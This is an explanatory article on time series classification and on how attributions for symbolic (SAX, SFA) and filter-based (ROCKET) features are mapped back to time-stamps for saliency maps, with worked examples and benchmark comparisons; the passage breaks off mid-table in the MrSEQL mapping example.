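# Mapping symbolic and frequency features back to time-stamps when explaining time series classifiers

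## Explaining a classifier by position: the basic terms

A time series is a list of measurements in a fixed order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the position of a hand on film. Time series classification means learning from labelled examples to assign a class to a new series. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) defines a data set as n pairs of a series and a label. Each series has m values, x₁ to xₘ, and the positions 1 to m are its time-stamps. The order of the values carries information because neighbouring values depend on one another.

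An explanation of why a classifier chose a class is usually a plot of the original series with the stretches that mattered in colour. This plot is fairly simple to produce when the classifier works on the raw values. But many accurate classifiers first turn the series into symbols, frequencies or filter responses, which must be mapped back to time-stamps to colour the plot, and this mapping can go wrong.

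### GunPoint and the UCR archive

The usual small example is GunPoint, which Chotirat Ann Ratanamahatana and Eamonn Keogh created in 2003. A man and a woman each perform two actions. In the Gun class, the actor draws a replica gun from a hip holster, points it at a target for about a second, puts it back and lets the hand drop. In the Point class, the actor makes the same movement with an index finger instead of a gun. Each series records the horizontal position of the centre of the actor's right hand in each video frame. The version in pyts, a Python library, has 50 training series and 150 test series, each with 150 time-stamps. The same two actors repeated the recording in 2018, with each action lasting five seconds at 30 frames a second, so a time-stamp in that recording is a thirtieth of a second.

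Both classes share a long plateau while the hand is on the target, and the useful differences are at the two ends. *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* (Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues, 2020) describes a small bump near the beginning, where the actor draws the gun. It also describes a small dip near the end of a Point series, where the hand moves past the holster because there is no gun to put away. A reader can check a highlighted stretch against these movements without training in signal processing, which is probably why GunPoint appears so often in papers on explanation.

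GunPoint belongs to the University of California, Riverside (UCR) archive, the usual benchmark for series with a single variable. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) traces the archive's growth from 16 data sets in 2002 to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. It calls GunPoint the "iris data" of the field, after the flower measurements used as a standard example in statistics. It also lists GunPoint among twelve data sets on which at least one algorithm had already reached 100% accuracy, so GunPoint is useful for illustrating methods but poor for ranking them. Newer collections include 30 additional single-variable data sets meant to reduce reliance on the archive, and 133 multivariate problems that Middlehurst and colleagues released in 2026.

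Most UCR series are z-normalised, meaning each has been shifted and scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Dau and colleagues use the GunPoint dataset to explain why. If the camera zoomed in a little, or the female actor wore high heels to the next session, the raw heights would change even though the action was the same. Normalisation removes these differences, but it also means that a value of zero no longer means "nothing is happening", which causes problems for several of the methods below.

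### What a saliency map is, and what a user wants from it

An attribution is a number that measures how much one input or feature contributed to a prediction. A saliency map assigns an attribution to every time-stamp in a series. Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) define the explanation of a series as such a map in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, and draw it as a heat map with warmer colours on the more important points.

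Their example user exercises while wearing accelerometers. The classifier labels a repetition as incorrect, and the person wants to know which part of the movement to change. A position is useful here because the person can connect a moment in the recording with what their body was doing. A cardiologist needs more than a position. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, point out that cardiologists read a heartbeat as a sequence of named waves and attach a clinical meaning to each. "Sample 137 was important" gives them the location of the evidence but not the pattern, which may be the height of a spike or the width of a wave.

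A saliency map is a local explanation, which concerns one decision about one series, while a global explanation concerns the whole model. For GunPoint, *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* (2023) gives a global view of the features the model uses to separate the two classes and a local view of the regions behind a single series' label. Local explanations do not automatically yield a global one. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that flat attribution scores cannot faithfully explain a whole time series model.

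An explanation can also be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model is finished, or it can come from a model designed to be readable. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". People need separate grounds to trust a post-hoc method, because its computation differs from the one that produced the prediction. *AnchorMoE* (2026) presents this as the main argument for models designed to be readable, and describes the outside checks that post-hoc methods need as unreliable.

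Those checks test for faithfulness. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, call an explanation faithful if the features with the highest attributions have the most effect on the prediction. Researchers test this by altering the highlighted values and observing the output. An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to someone who knows the subject. A faithful explanation can therefore look implausible when a classifier reaches the right label using features an expert would not expect. *TimeSAE* (2026) notes that true feature importance is rarely available, and its heartbeat experiment treats the QRS interval, the sharp spike of each beat, as the correct explanation, which is where a cardiologist would look. If a classifier had learned to use a later wave instead, a faithful map would score lower in that experiment.

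The same mistake is easy to make with GunPoint. Le Nguyen and colleagues note that their highlighted regions agree with those of earlier studies, and take this as a sign that their method can identify the key regions. The agreement is good evidence that the bump and the dip separate the classes, but weaker evidence about what their classifier used. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) is more cautious about a similar result. The plateau contributes nothing in its maps for two neural networks, as one would hope, but the paper adds that this cannot confirm which network extracted the most informative stretches, since all the algorithms were about equally accurate.

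### Reading the weights of a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here b is a constant and d is the number of features. With two classes, a score above zero predicts one class and a score below zero predicts the other. The sign of a weight shows which class the feature is evidence for, and the size of the weight shows how strongly the feature affects the score, if the features are on comparable scales.

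If the features are the raw values, feature j is time-stamp j, so anyone can plot the weights above the series. Serramazza and colleagues use the weights of the Ridge classifier, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to explain it this way. Such a model treats the series as a row in a table and ignores the order of the columns. It can represent "the hand is high at time-stamp 20" but not "the hand makes a small bump somewhere near the start". If an actor draws half a second late, at 30 frames a second, the bump shifts by 15 time-stamps and no longer lines up with the weights for it.

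The usual remedy is to replace the raw values with transformed features, which are quantities the classifier computes from the series, such as how often a pattern occurs. Each way of describing a series is called a domain. The time domain describes it by its values at time-stamps, and the frequency domain by the strengths of sine waves. A classifier that uses transformed features can still be linear, but its weights are much harder to interpret.

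The GunPoint model of Le Nguyen and colleagues, for example, slides a window of fixed length along the series and uses SAX, which works from the averages of short segments, to turn each window into a word of 16 letters from an alphabet of four. Its features are pieces of these words. The piece "cbaab", in windows of 42 time-stamps, has the largest weight, 0.066. In windows of 53, "db" has a weight of 0.062 and "bbbbbbaaa" has −0.061. Each letter in a window of 53 covers a little over three time-stamps, so "db" records a change of two levels within about seven. The weight does not show where among the 150 time-stamps that change occurred, or whether it occurred more than once. A reader can inspect the list of features and weights but cannot tell from it which part of the series the model used.

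ROCKET takes this further. It runs many random filters over the series and summarises each filter's response by its maximum and by the proportion of positive values. It then passes the resulting features, about 20,000 in total, to a linear classifier. Each maximum comes from one place in the series, while each proportion is calculated over the whole series.

### Six attribution methods

Six methods recur in the literature on these classifiers. Below, f is the score for a class, x is the input, and x′ is a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of evidence. The formulas for the gradient-based methods follow *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

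Occlusion replaces one value or a short stretch of the series with a default and records how much the classifier's score changes. It works without access to the model's internals. The result depends on the default and the length of the stretch.

Gradient times input multiplies each value by the slope of the score with respect to that value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. It needs only one backward pass through the model, but it can miss an important feature where the score is locally flat.

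Integrated gradients repairs this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The attributions then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), but they still depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½, while with (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

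Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a neural network's output score backwards, layer by layer, as relevance. The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its activation, where each contribution is the input times its connection weight. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, also matters when moving attributions from one domain to another.

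SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It adds features one at a time, records how much the model's expected prediction changes when a given feature is added, and averages that change over all possible orders. The number of feature subsets doubles with each additional feature, so Serramazza and colleagues divide each channel of a series into ten segments and treat each as one feature.

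LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching off parts of it, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a small linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee proved that with a particular weighting, this regression returns Shapley values.

For a linear classifier with independent features, SHAP reduces to a short formula, which Lundberg and Lee give as a corollary:

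φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

This is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average over the data. Before feature j is added, it contributes wⱼE[xⱼ] to the expected score, and afterwards it contributes wⱼxⱼ. The other features don't affect this change, so it is the same in every order, and averaging over the orders doesn't alter it. The attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

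Suppose a classifier gives a word's count a weight of 0.06, and the word occurs twice in an average series. Relative to that average, the word contributes 0.06 for a series with three occurrences and −0.12 for a series with none. The second contribution is larger in magnitude, but there is no location to colour because the word does not occur in that series.

The formula also makes the methods easier to compare. On a linear classifier, occlusion and integrated gradients give wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), and gradient times input gives wⱼxⱼ. They differ from SHAP only in what they compare the value with. The relations are more complicated for deep networks. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved conditions under which four gradient-based methods coincide or approximate each other. Outside such conditions,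 the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A comparison value is especially hard to choose for time series. A black pixel can represent an empty part of an image, but Menadjiev and colleagues observe that a stretch of a heartbeat has no natural "off" state. Software often defaults to zero, which after z-normalisation is just the mean of the series. In GunPoint, one of Rezaei and Liu's examples, a hand at rest produces nearly constant values that need not be zero. Occluding that stretch with zeros can therefore insert a movement that never happened.

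### Evidence in one domain, display in another

All six methods return attributions for the features they receive. If those are a classifier's transformed features, the attributions are for words or frequencies, but the user looks at a curve over time. Mapping back turns these attributions into a saliency map over time-stamps.

Mapping back to time-stamps seems natural for some features, such as symbolic words, because each word comes from a window with a position in the series. It is harder for frequencies. Rezaei and Liu explain a neural network's decision on FordA, a UCR data set of sensor recordings, in both the frequency and time domains. A few components dominate the frequency-domain explanation, while the time-domain explanation of the same model is complex and hard to follow. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, use occlusion to show why.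 Covering a few consecutive time-stamps can destroy a local shape and lower the classifier's score. The same cover barely disturbs a wave that runs through the whole series, so the score hardly changes and the map shows little importance at those time-stamps, even if the wave decided the class.

Le Nguyen and colleagues built a system that can combine SAX words with words built from the Fourier transform (a description of a series as a sum of sine waves), but they highlighted only the SAX features. They wrote that the same mapping was technically possible for the Fourier words, but that they knew of no good way to visualise the impact of such features and that people find a display in the time domain more intuitive. The Fourier features, though not highlighted, helped make the combined classifier more accurate than one using either kind of word alone.

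## Why classifiers use words and frequencies instead of raw values

Researchers accept features that are hard to display because a linear classifier on raw values fails on some very simple problems. In one such problem, every series is zero except for two spikes of height 1, which are adjacent in class A and separated by one time-stamp in class B. The pair can occur anywhere in the series. Suppose a linear classifier with weights wᵢ and bias b gave every series in A a positive score and every series in B a negative one. Class A includes a series with spikes at time-stamps 1 and 2 and another with spikes at 3 and 4, and their scores add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄. Class B includes a series with spikes at 1 and 3 and another with spikes at 2 and 4, and their scores add up to the same number. That number cannot be both positive and negative, so no linear classifier on raw values can solve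 this problem, however much data it has. A linear classifier can solve it if it is given a single feature that counts adjacent spikes.

A linear classifier on raw values also fails when the classes differ in frequency. Suppose class A contains sine waves that repeat every 8 time-stamps and class B contains sine waves that repeat every 10, each starting at a random point in its cycle. Shifting a wave by half a cycle flips its sign at every time-stamp, so each class contains the negative of every wave in it. The scores of a wave and its negative average to the constant b in both classes, so again no weights can separate the classes. A feature that measures how strongly a series follows an 8-step wave does separate them, although no single time-stamp distinguishes them.

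Noise is a milder problem. Suppose a series steps up by half a unit and every value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The step is too small to see at any one time-stamp, but averaging 16 values reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/√16 = 0.25. A linear classifier could learn to average the raw values if the step always came at the same place, but it would have to estimate many weights from noisy examples, which is hard with as few training series as GunPoint has.

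However, Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues (2018) warn in *Interpretable Time Series Classification using All-Subsequence Learning and Symbolic Representations* that any transformation of the series loses information, so even the best single one may leave out what the task needs.

### SAX: words from averages

Lin and colleagues introduced SAX in 2003. It turns a stretch of numbers into a word in three steps:

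1. Standardise (z-normalise) the values.
2. Cut the stretch into equal segments and replace each segment with its average.
3. Replace each average with a letter, according to the range it falls in.

With four letters, the boundaries between the ranges are −0.6745, 0 and 0.6745. These divide a normal distribution into four equally likely parts, so each letter should appear about equally often if the values are roughly normal.

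Take the series 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 4, 4. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is about 1.58, so the standardised values are −1.26, −1.26, −0.63, −0.63, 1.26, 1.26, 0.63 and 0.63. Averaging them in pairs gives −1.26, −0.63, 1.26 and 0.63. If the letters rise from a to d, the first average falls below the lowest cut and becomes a. The second lies just above that cut and becomes b, the third becomes d, and the fourth becomes c, so the word is "abdc". The direction of the letters is a convention, and Le Nguyen and colleagues draw them from the top down, which would make the same series "dcab".

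The word keeps only the rough shape of the series. Small changes in the values usually don't change the word, which is how SAX suppresses noise, but an average near a cut can cross it and change a letter. If the two 2s in the example drop to 1.8, the second average falls to −0.71 and the word becomes "aadc".

As with whole series, standardising removes differences in level and amplitude, so 10, 10, 20, 20, 50, 50, 40, 40 also gives "abdc". This discards useful information when two classes differ mainly in level or amplitude. *FERRETS*, a recent word-counting method (Guillaume, 2026), therefore adds a separate word that records the mean and standard deviation of each stretch. Leaving this word out lowered accuracy in all three benchmark collections, mostly on series longer than 700 values, though few of the drops were statistically significant.

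### SFA: words from waves

The discrete Fourier transform describes the same stretch as a sum of waves, each of which fits into the stretch a whole number of times. For a stretch of w standardised values z₀ to z_{w−1}, the coefficient of the wave with h cycles is

ẑ_h = (1/w) Σ z_t e^{−2πi h t/w}, summed over t = 0, …, w − 1

The exponential is shorthand for two comparisons. The real part of the coefficient is found by multiplying the values by a cosine with h cycles and averaging the products. The imaginary part is found the same way with a negated sine. If the series rises and falls together with the wave, the products are mostly positive and the average is large. Each coefficient has two numbers because a wave has a starting point as well as a strength. Shifting a repeating wave along the stretch changes the real and imaginary parts but not the strength, √(real² + imaginary²).

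In the example above, the first coefficient has a real part of −0.43 and an imaginary part of 0.49. The third has a real part of −0.20 and an imaginary part of 0.18, and the second and fourth are zero. The first coefficient represents one slow wave across the whole stretch and accounts for about 85% of the variation. The third represents a wave with three cycles and accounts for the rest. The first coefficient alone shows that the series starts low and ends high, but not that it jumps sharply in the middle.

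SFA, which Schäfer and Högqvist published in 2012, makes a word from the first few Fourier coefficients. An eight-letter word uses four coefficients, with one letter for each real part and one for each imaginary part. The later coefficients describe fast fluctuations, and dropping them removes much of the noise.

To set the breakpoints between letters, SFA transforms every stretch of the chosen length in the training series and collects the values for each position in the word. It then divides each position's values into ranges that hold equal numbers of values. Each position has its own breakpoints because the first coefficient may vary far more than the fourth.

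A letter's meaning therefore depends on its position in the word. Suppose there are two letters and the training medians for the first coefficient are −0.6 for the real part and 0.6 for the imaginary part. The example's real part, −0.43, is above its median, so it becomes b. The imaginary part, 0.49, is larger but below its median, so it becomes a. In an example from Le Nguyen and colleagues, the word "dabb" ends in two b's. The first covers values from 0.64 to 1.34 and the second from −0.59 to 1.55. Their learner searches for pieces of words and would have treated both b's as the same symbol, so they numbered the letters by position, writing the word as d₁a₂b₃b₄.

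SAX and SFA words look alike, and the same learning algorithm can use both. But a SAX letter describes one segment of a stretch of the time series, while an SFA letter describes a wave that runs through the whole stretch.

### From words to counts

A single word would be too coarse for a whole series, so classifiers slide a window along it one time-stamp at a time and turn each window into a word. A series of 150 time-stamps with a window of length 42 gives 150 − 42 + 1 = 109 words. The classifiers then count how often each word occurs and discard the positions. This handles patterns that can occur anywhere, since a bump near the start and a bump near the end add to the same count.

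Word counts also depend little on where a rhythm starts. Suppose a window of 8 time-stamps slides along a sine wave that repeats every 8 time-stamps, and each window becomes a two-letter word based on the first coefficient, with both cuts at zero. The words "ba", "bb", "ab" and "aa" then repeat in that order, each lasting about two time-stamps. In a long series, each word makes up about a quarter of the total wherever the wave started.

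SAX usually standardises each window separately, so it can recognise a shape at any height and size. But in a nearly flat window, such as one on the plateau of a GunPoint series, standardising enlarges a small tremor to the size of a real movement, and the two can produce the same word.

Neighbouring windows share all but one of their values, so they often give the same word several times in a row. Many methods keep only the first word of each run, so that "abba abba abba abbc" becomes "abba abbc". Otherwise a long plateau could fill the counts with copies of one word. Le Nguyen and colleagues remove repeats this way for both SAX and SFA. When Guillaume removed them in FERRETS, accuracy on the UCR archive fell significantly, perhaps because the length of a run reflects how long a pattern lasted. FERRETS instead counts every window and dampens large counts with 1 + ln(count), so 100 occurrences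 count as about 5.6. *Revisiting WEASEL 2.0* (Higgins, Carrigan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same damping in WEASEL 2.0, another word-counting method, and found no significant change in accuracy on 22 data sets.

The window length determines what a word can describe. A short window fits the small bump as the GunPoint actor draws the gun, while a long one covers the whole arm movement. Nobody knows the right length in advance, and searching for it is slow, so most recent methods use many lengths at once. Le Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, MrSEQL, starts with windows of 16 values and lengthens them in steps of √L, where L is the length of the series. Newer methods also use dilation, which spreads a window out by skipping values. For example, a window of 8 values spaced 18 apart spans 127 time-stamps.

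With 4 letters and words of 16 letters, there are 4¹⁶ possible words, or more than 4 billion, for every window length. The methods differ largely in how they handle so many possible features. Bag-of-patterns counted SAX words and gave a new series the label of the training series with the most similar counts. SAX-VSM (2013) replaced the individual training series with one weighted list of words per class, and already marked high-scoring words on the original series. BOSS (2015) switched to SFA words and combined many models with different settings. WEASEL (2017) gathered SFA words from many window lengths in one large table, kept those that a statistical test linked to the classes, and trained a linear classifier on them. The table took so much memory that Le Nguyen and colleagues could not complete their runs on a PC with 16 GB. Their MrSEQL (2019) used both SAX and SFA and searched for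 useful pieces of words without listing every candidate. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2021), in *MrSQM*, made the search faster by drawing pieces at random and then filtering them with a test like WEASEL's. MrSQM took an hour and a half on 112 data sets, compared with 10 hours for MrSEQL.

WEASEL 2.0 (2023) instead limits the words themselves to a two-letter alphabet and at most eight positions, so each combination of settings has no more than 256 words. FERRETS inherits this design and keeps every word that occurs in the training data, without using the class labels.

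### ROCKET: random filters

*ROCKET* (Dempster, Petitjean and Webb, 2019) uses random filters instead of letters. A filter is a short list of weights that slides along the series. At each position, the weights multiply the values beneath them, and the sum of the products is the filter's response. The response is high where the series has a shape like the filter's.

*Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023), a large comparison of classifiers, illustrates this with the filter −1, 0, 1, which subtracts each value from the one two places later. On the series 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 4, 4, its responses are 1, 1, 3, 3, −1 and −1. ROCKET reduces these six numbers to two, their maximum (3) and the proportion that are positive (4/6, or 0.67).

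ROCKET also adds a random constant, the bias, to every response of a filter. A bias of −1.5 leaves only the two responses of 3 positive, so the proportion of positive responses falls to 0.33. With different biases, the same filter can measure how much of the series rises at all and how much rises steeply.

By default there are 10,000 filters. Each has 7, 9 or 11 random weights, shifted so that they average zero, along with a random bias and a random spacing between the values it reads. The filters stay fixed during training, which sets only the weights of the linear classifier that receives the two summaries of every filter. Most filters match no useful shape, but some come close to one, and the classifier can combine a little information from many of them. Dempster and colleagues suggest that random filters may have an advantage on small data sets, where a neural network has trouble learning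 good ones.

The features combine aspects of the time domain and the frequency domain. A filter responds to a shape, but it also responds more to some frequencies than to others, and wider spacing makes it sensitive to slower waves. When Dempster and colleagues removed the varied spacing, accuracy clearly dropped.

One abnormal heartbeat in a long recording can raise a filter's maximum but barely affect the proportion, while a slight change in every beat can shift the proportion with little effect on the maximum. On most of the 40 data sets tested, using the proportion alone was much more accurate than using the maximum alone. Adding the maximum to the proportion improved accuracy slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant.

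The successor dropped the maximum altogether. Dempster, Schmidt and Webb (2021), in *MINIROCKET*, replaced the random filters with a fixed set of 84, each made of six weights of −1 and three of 2. It keeps only the proportion, which for a series X, a filter W and a threshold b is

PPV = (1/n) Σ [X ∗ W > b]

Here X ∗ W stands for the n responses, and the bracket is 1 where a response exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. MiniRocket matched ROCKET's accuracy on 109 data sets and took 8 minutes on one processor core, compared with about two hours for ROCKET. However, it omits the only ROCKET summary that has a location in the series.

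Hydra, a later method from the same line of work, arranges its filters in groups. At each time-stamp, only the filter with the strongest response in its group contributes. *The Meta-Learning Gap* (2025) compares this with a dictionary, because Hydra counts how often each filter has the strongest response, much as a word-based method counts how often each word occurs.

### Time or frequency: which is more accurate?

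Le Nguyen and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2019. They trained the same kind of linear classifier on SAX words, on SFA words and on both, and tested each version on the 85 data sets then in the UCR archive. The table gives the average ranks of these three versions among the eight they built, where a lower rank means fewer errors.

| Type of data (number of data sets) | SAX words | SFA words | Both |
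|---|---|---|---|
| Image outlines (29) | 4.17 | 3.24 | 2.59 |
| Sensor readings (16) | 3.34 | 3.16 | 2.22 |
| Motion (14) | 3.79 | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| Spectrographs (7) | 4.50 | 3.93 | 3.36 |
| Heartbeats (7) | 2.93 | 2.57 | 1.71 |
| Electric devices (6) | 1.50 | 4.83 | 2.67 |
| Simulated (6) | 2.75 | 3.67 | 1.75 |

SFA words did better on motion and image outlines, and SAX words did better on electric devices, where adding SFA words to SAX words made the rank worse. The combination came first on the other six types. The gap for electric devices is wide, but it is based on six data sets and one split into training and test series. Ranks also do not measure the size of the differences in accuracy. SAX and SFA did not differ significantly over the whole archive when each used a single window length. Most of the improvement came from using many window lengths and then both domains.

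Results from later studies differ on whether combining SAX and SFA words improves accuracy. Using 112 data sets, Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that SFA was faster than SAX and more accurate with all four of their feature selection methods. Adding SAX words to SFA words in various proportions brought no gain. They still recommend leaving the choice to the user, because the accuracies were similar on many data sets and their classifier, MrSQM, can draw a saliency map from SAX features. In FERRETS, however, removing either kind of word lowered accuracy significantly. The results may differ because MrSQM uses three to six letters and FERRETS only two, so each FERRETS word carries less information and adding words from a second domain may help more.

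It is also hard to confirm that Fourier words work poorly on data from electric devices. WEASEL 2.0 uses only Fourier words, and Higgins and colleagues measured its mean accuracy at 77% on device data and 95% on heartbeats, but device data may simply be harder to classify. FERRETS uses both kinds of word and compares well with other methods on device data, but those series are also among the longest in the archive, and FERRETS does better on long series in general.

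Speech gives a more intuitive example of why classifiers use frequencies. In *Time-Series Classification with Multivariate Statistical Dependence Features*, Sun, Hu and Príncipe (2026) trained a small neural network on 4,000 recordings of 16 speakers saying the digits "zero" to "nine". They cut each recording into short windows and gave the network either each window's waveform or the strengths of its frequencies. When they plotted the learned features for randomly chosen recordings, "two" and "three" looked very similar if the network had been given waveforms, but clearly different if it had been given frequencies. They explain that converting the waveform to frequencies puts the input in order of frequency, so the network does not have to relearn the same sound at every position in the window.

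This comparison is limited evidence because it consists of plots of training recordings. Sun and colleagues used frequencies in all later experiments, reaching 99.39% accuracy, and give no accuracy figure for waveforms. Their tests of window length are more informative. Windows of about 50 samples worked best. Those under 30 held too little information about frequency, and very long ones mixed several speech sounds, which hurt performance most on short words such as "six" and "eight". The usefulness of a frequency feature therefore depends on the length of its window, which also limits how precisely anyone can say when the sound occurred.

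### Where these methods stand in 2026

Classifiers that count words fell behind those that use random filters after 2019, but have since caught up with most of them. Higgins and colleagues reran the main methods on 114 UCR data sets with the same software and hardware. In the results below, WEASEL 2.0 has the highest median accuracy, and the first WEASEL and cBOSS, a faster version of BOSS, are well behind.

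| Classifier | Features | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEASEL 2.0 | SFA words | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| MultiRocket | filters, with more summaries | 86.7% | 91.8% |
| MiniRocket | filters | 86.1% | 90.9% |
| ROCKET | filters | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| Hydra | competing filters | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| WEASEL | SFA words | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| cBOSS | SFA words | 81.6% | 85.8% |

In paired tests, only MultiRocket was significantly more accurate than WEASEL 2.0, even though MultiRocket had the lower median. The top classifiers differ so little that the choice of data sets can change their order.

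The most accurate classifiers combine several kinds of feature. Middlehurst and colleagues found two clear leaders in 2023: a combination of MultiRocket and Hydra, and HIVE-COTE 2, a large ensemble of classifiers from different families. Both still lead the established methods in *CADENCE* (2026), which reports mean accuracies on 109 data sets of 88.95% for HIVE-COTE 2 and 88.18% for the MultiRocket and Hydra combination. Hydra alone reaches 87.14%, and ROCKET and the first WEASEL rank below it. CADENCE itself, a new combination of two models, reaches 88.64%, which does not differ significantly from either leader.

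Guillaume's comparison from November 2026 shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing words. On 112 data sets, FERRETS was on average 1.5 percentage points less accurate than HIVE-COTE 2 and 0.8 points less accurate than the combination of MultiRocket and Hydra, which took almost 25 times as long to train and predict. It did not differ significantly from MiniRocket or WEASEL 2.0 overall, but it led MiniRocket by 2.4 points on series longer than 700 values and trailed it by 1.7 points on short series with little training data, although the second gap was not significant. Each FERRETS feature, unlike a filter's proportion of positive values, decodes to a particular word with a known window length and spacing, which a user can look up in the series.

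Large pretrained models have not replaced these methods on the archive so far. Guillaume compared FERRETS with five time series foundation models, which are neural networks that learn general features from large collections of series before being applied to a task. All five were significantly less accurate than FERRETS, and the best of them, MantisV2, was 1.7 points behind. Guillaume used one split of the data and kept the pretrained weights fixed, so further training on each data set could narrow the gap.

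## First view: a symbolic feature can be traced to the time-stamps it came from

Researchers can map a word back to the time series because they know the position of each window that produced it. If a classifier gives weight to a word, they can find those windows and colour them.

The case is strongest for a linear classifier on raw word counts. The count of a word is the number of windows that produced it, so the classifier's score can be written in two ways:

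f = b + Σₖ wₖ · countₖ = b + Σₚ w(p)

The sum over k goes through the words and the sum over p goes through the windows, where w(p) is the weight of the word that window p produced. If a word has a weight of 0.06 and three windows produce it, each of those windows adds exactly 0.06 to the score. This number follows from the classifier's arithmetic, whereas occlusion and LIME have to alter the series and observe the output to get one.

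The formula gives no rule for dividing a window's contribution among its time-stamps. It also fails for classifiers that dampen their counts. If the feature is 1 + ln(count), the second occurrence of a word adds 0.69 and the tenth adds only 0.11, so someone has to decide how to divide the credit among the ten windows.

Guillaume contrasts words, which have a location, with MiniRocket's filters. This contrast is a little overstated, since the proportion of positive responses is also a count over positions. But a reader can infer from a word roughly what the window looked like, while many different shapes can cause a positive response, which only means that a weighted sum exceeded a threshold.

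### SAX-VSM: colouring a series by its words

In 2013, Senin and Malinchik, in *SAX-VSM*, coloured series in this way. They pool the SAX words from all the training series of a class into one collection, and give each word a weight with a formula from text search:

weight = log(1 + n) × log₁₀(N / N′)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the class, N is the number of classes, and N′ is the number of classes in which the word occurs. With three classes, the second factor is 0.48 for a word found in only one class, 0.18 for a word in two, and zero for a word in all three. With two classes, as in GunPoint, a word that occurs in both gets no weight, even if it is a hundred times more common in one of them. Windows on the GunPoint plateau look much the same in both classes, so most of their words should have zero weight.

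JMotif's web page *SAX-VSM Algorithm* explains that the classifier converts a new series to words using the same SAX settings as for the training data. It then compares the series' word counts with each class's list of weights by cosine similarity. This multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. The classifier assigns the series to the class with the highest similarity.

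To colour a time-stamp, Senin and Malinchik take every window that covers it, add the weight of each window's word in the series' own class, and subtract its weight in the other classes. They tested this on Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, a synthetic data set with three shapes. The strongest colours fell on the features that define each shape, which are the cylinder's jump, plateau and drop, the bell's gradual climb, and the funnel's jump and gradual decline. Because a formula generates these series, researchers know where the classes differ, so this is a firmer check than judging whether the colours look sensible on recorded data.

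The colours only approximate the classifier's decision. The classifier divides each class's weights by the length of that class's list, but the colouring rule does not, so it can favour a class with a longer list. The three coloured series also came from the training set, so all their words were already in their own class's collection. A new series with unfamiliar words would be a harder test.

### MrSEQL's mapping, line by line

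MrSEQL learns its weights with logistic regression, a linear classifier, instead of computing them with a fixed formula. Its features are pieces of words, and each piece belongs to a particular window length, word length and alphabet size. The mapping algorithm of Le Nguyen and colleagues takes one feature and one series:

1. Make a row of zeros as long as the series.
2. Convert the series to SAX words with the feature's own window length, word length and alphabet size.
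3. Find every place where the feature occurs in those words.
4. At each place, add the feature's coefficient divided by the number of places.

The second step matters because the same letters mean different things at different settings. "db" describes a change over about seven time-stamps in a window of 53, but over two or three in a window of 20. The third step can narrow the location to part of a window, because each letter in a SAX word has its own segment. The algorithm defines a "place" as a single index, but the published maps highlight whole stretches, so every time-stamp under the matching letters probably receives the amount.

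The division in the fourth step stops a feature from gaining colour just because it occurs often. This makes sense if the classifier only uses whether a piece is present, because five occurrences then affect the score no more than one does. If the classifier used the number of occurrences, each match should get the full coefficient, as in the formula above.

Take the series 1, 2, 6, 3, 1, 0, 5, 1, which has a peak at time-stamp 3 and another at time-stamp 7. Suppose there are only two letters, a for a segment below the window's mean and b for a segment above it. The classifier has two features:

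- "aba" in windows of three values, with one value per letter and a coefficient of 0.6
- "aa" in windows of six values, with two values per letter and a coefficient of −0.2

Windows of three give the words "aab", "aba", "baa", "baa", "aab" and "aba". The feature "aba" occurs twice, at time-stamps 2 to 4 and 6 to 8, so each match receives 0.3. Windows of six give "aba", "baa" and "bab". The piece "aa" occurs once, in the last two letters of "baa". That window starts at time-stamp 2, so the two letters cover time-stamps 4 to 7, which receive −0.2. Adding the rows for the two features gives the map:

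| Time-stamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| From "aba" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
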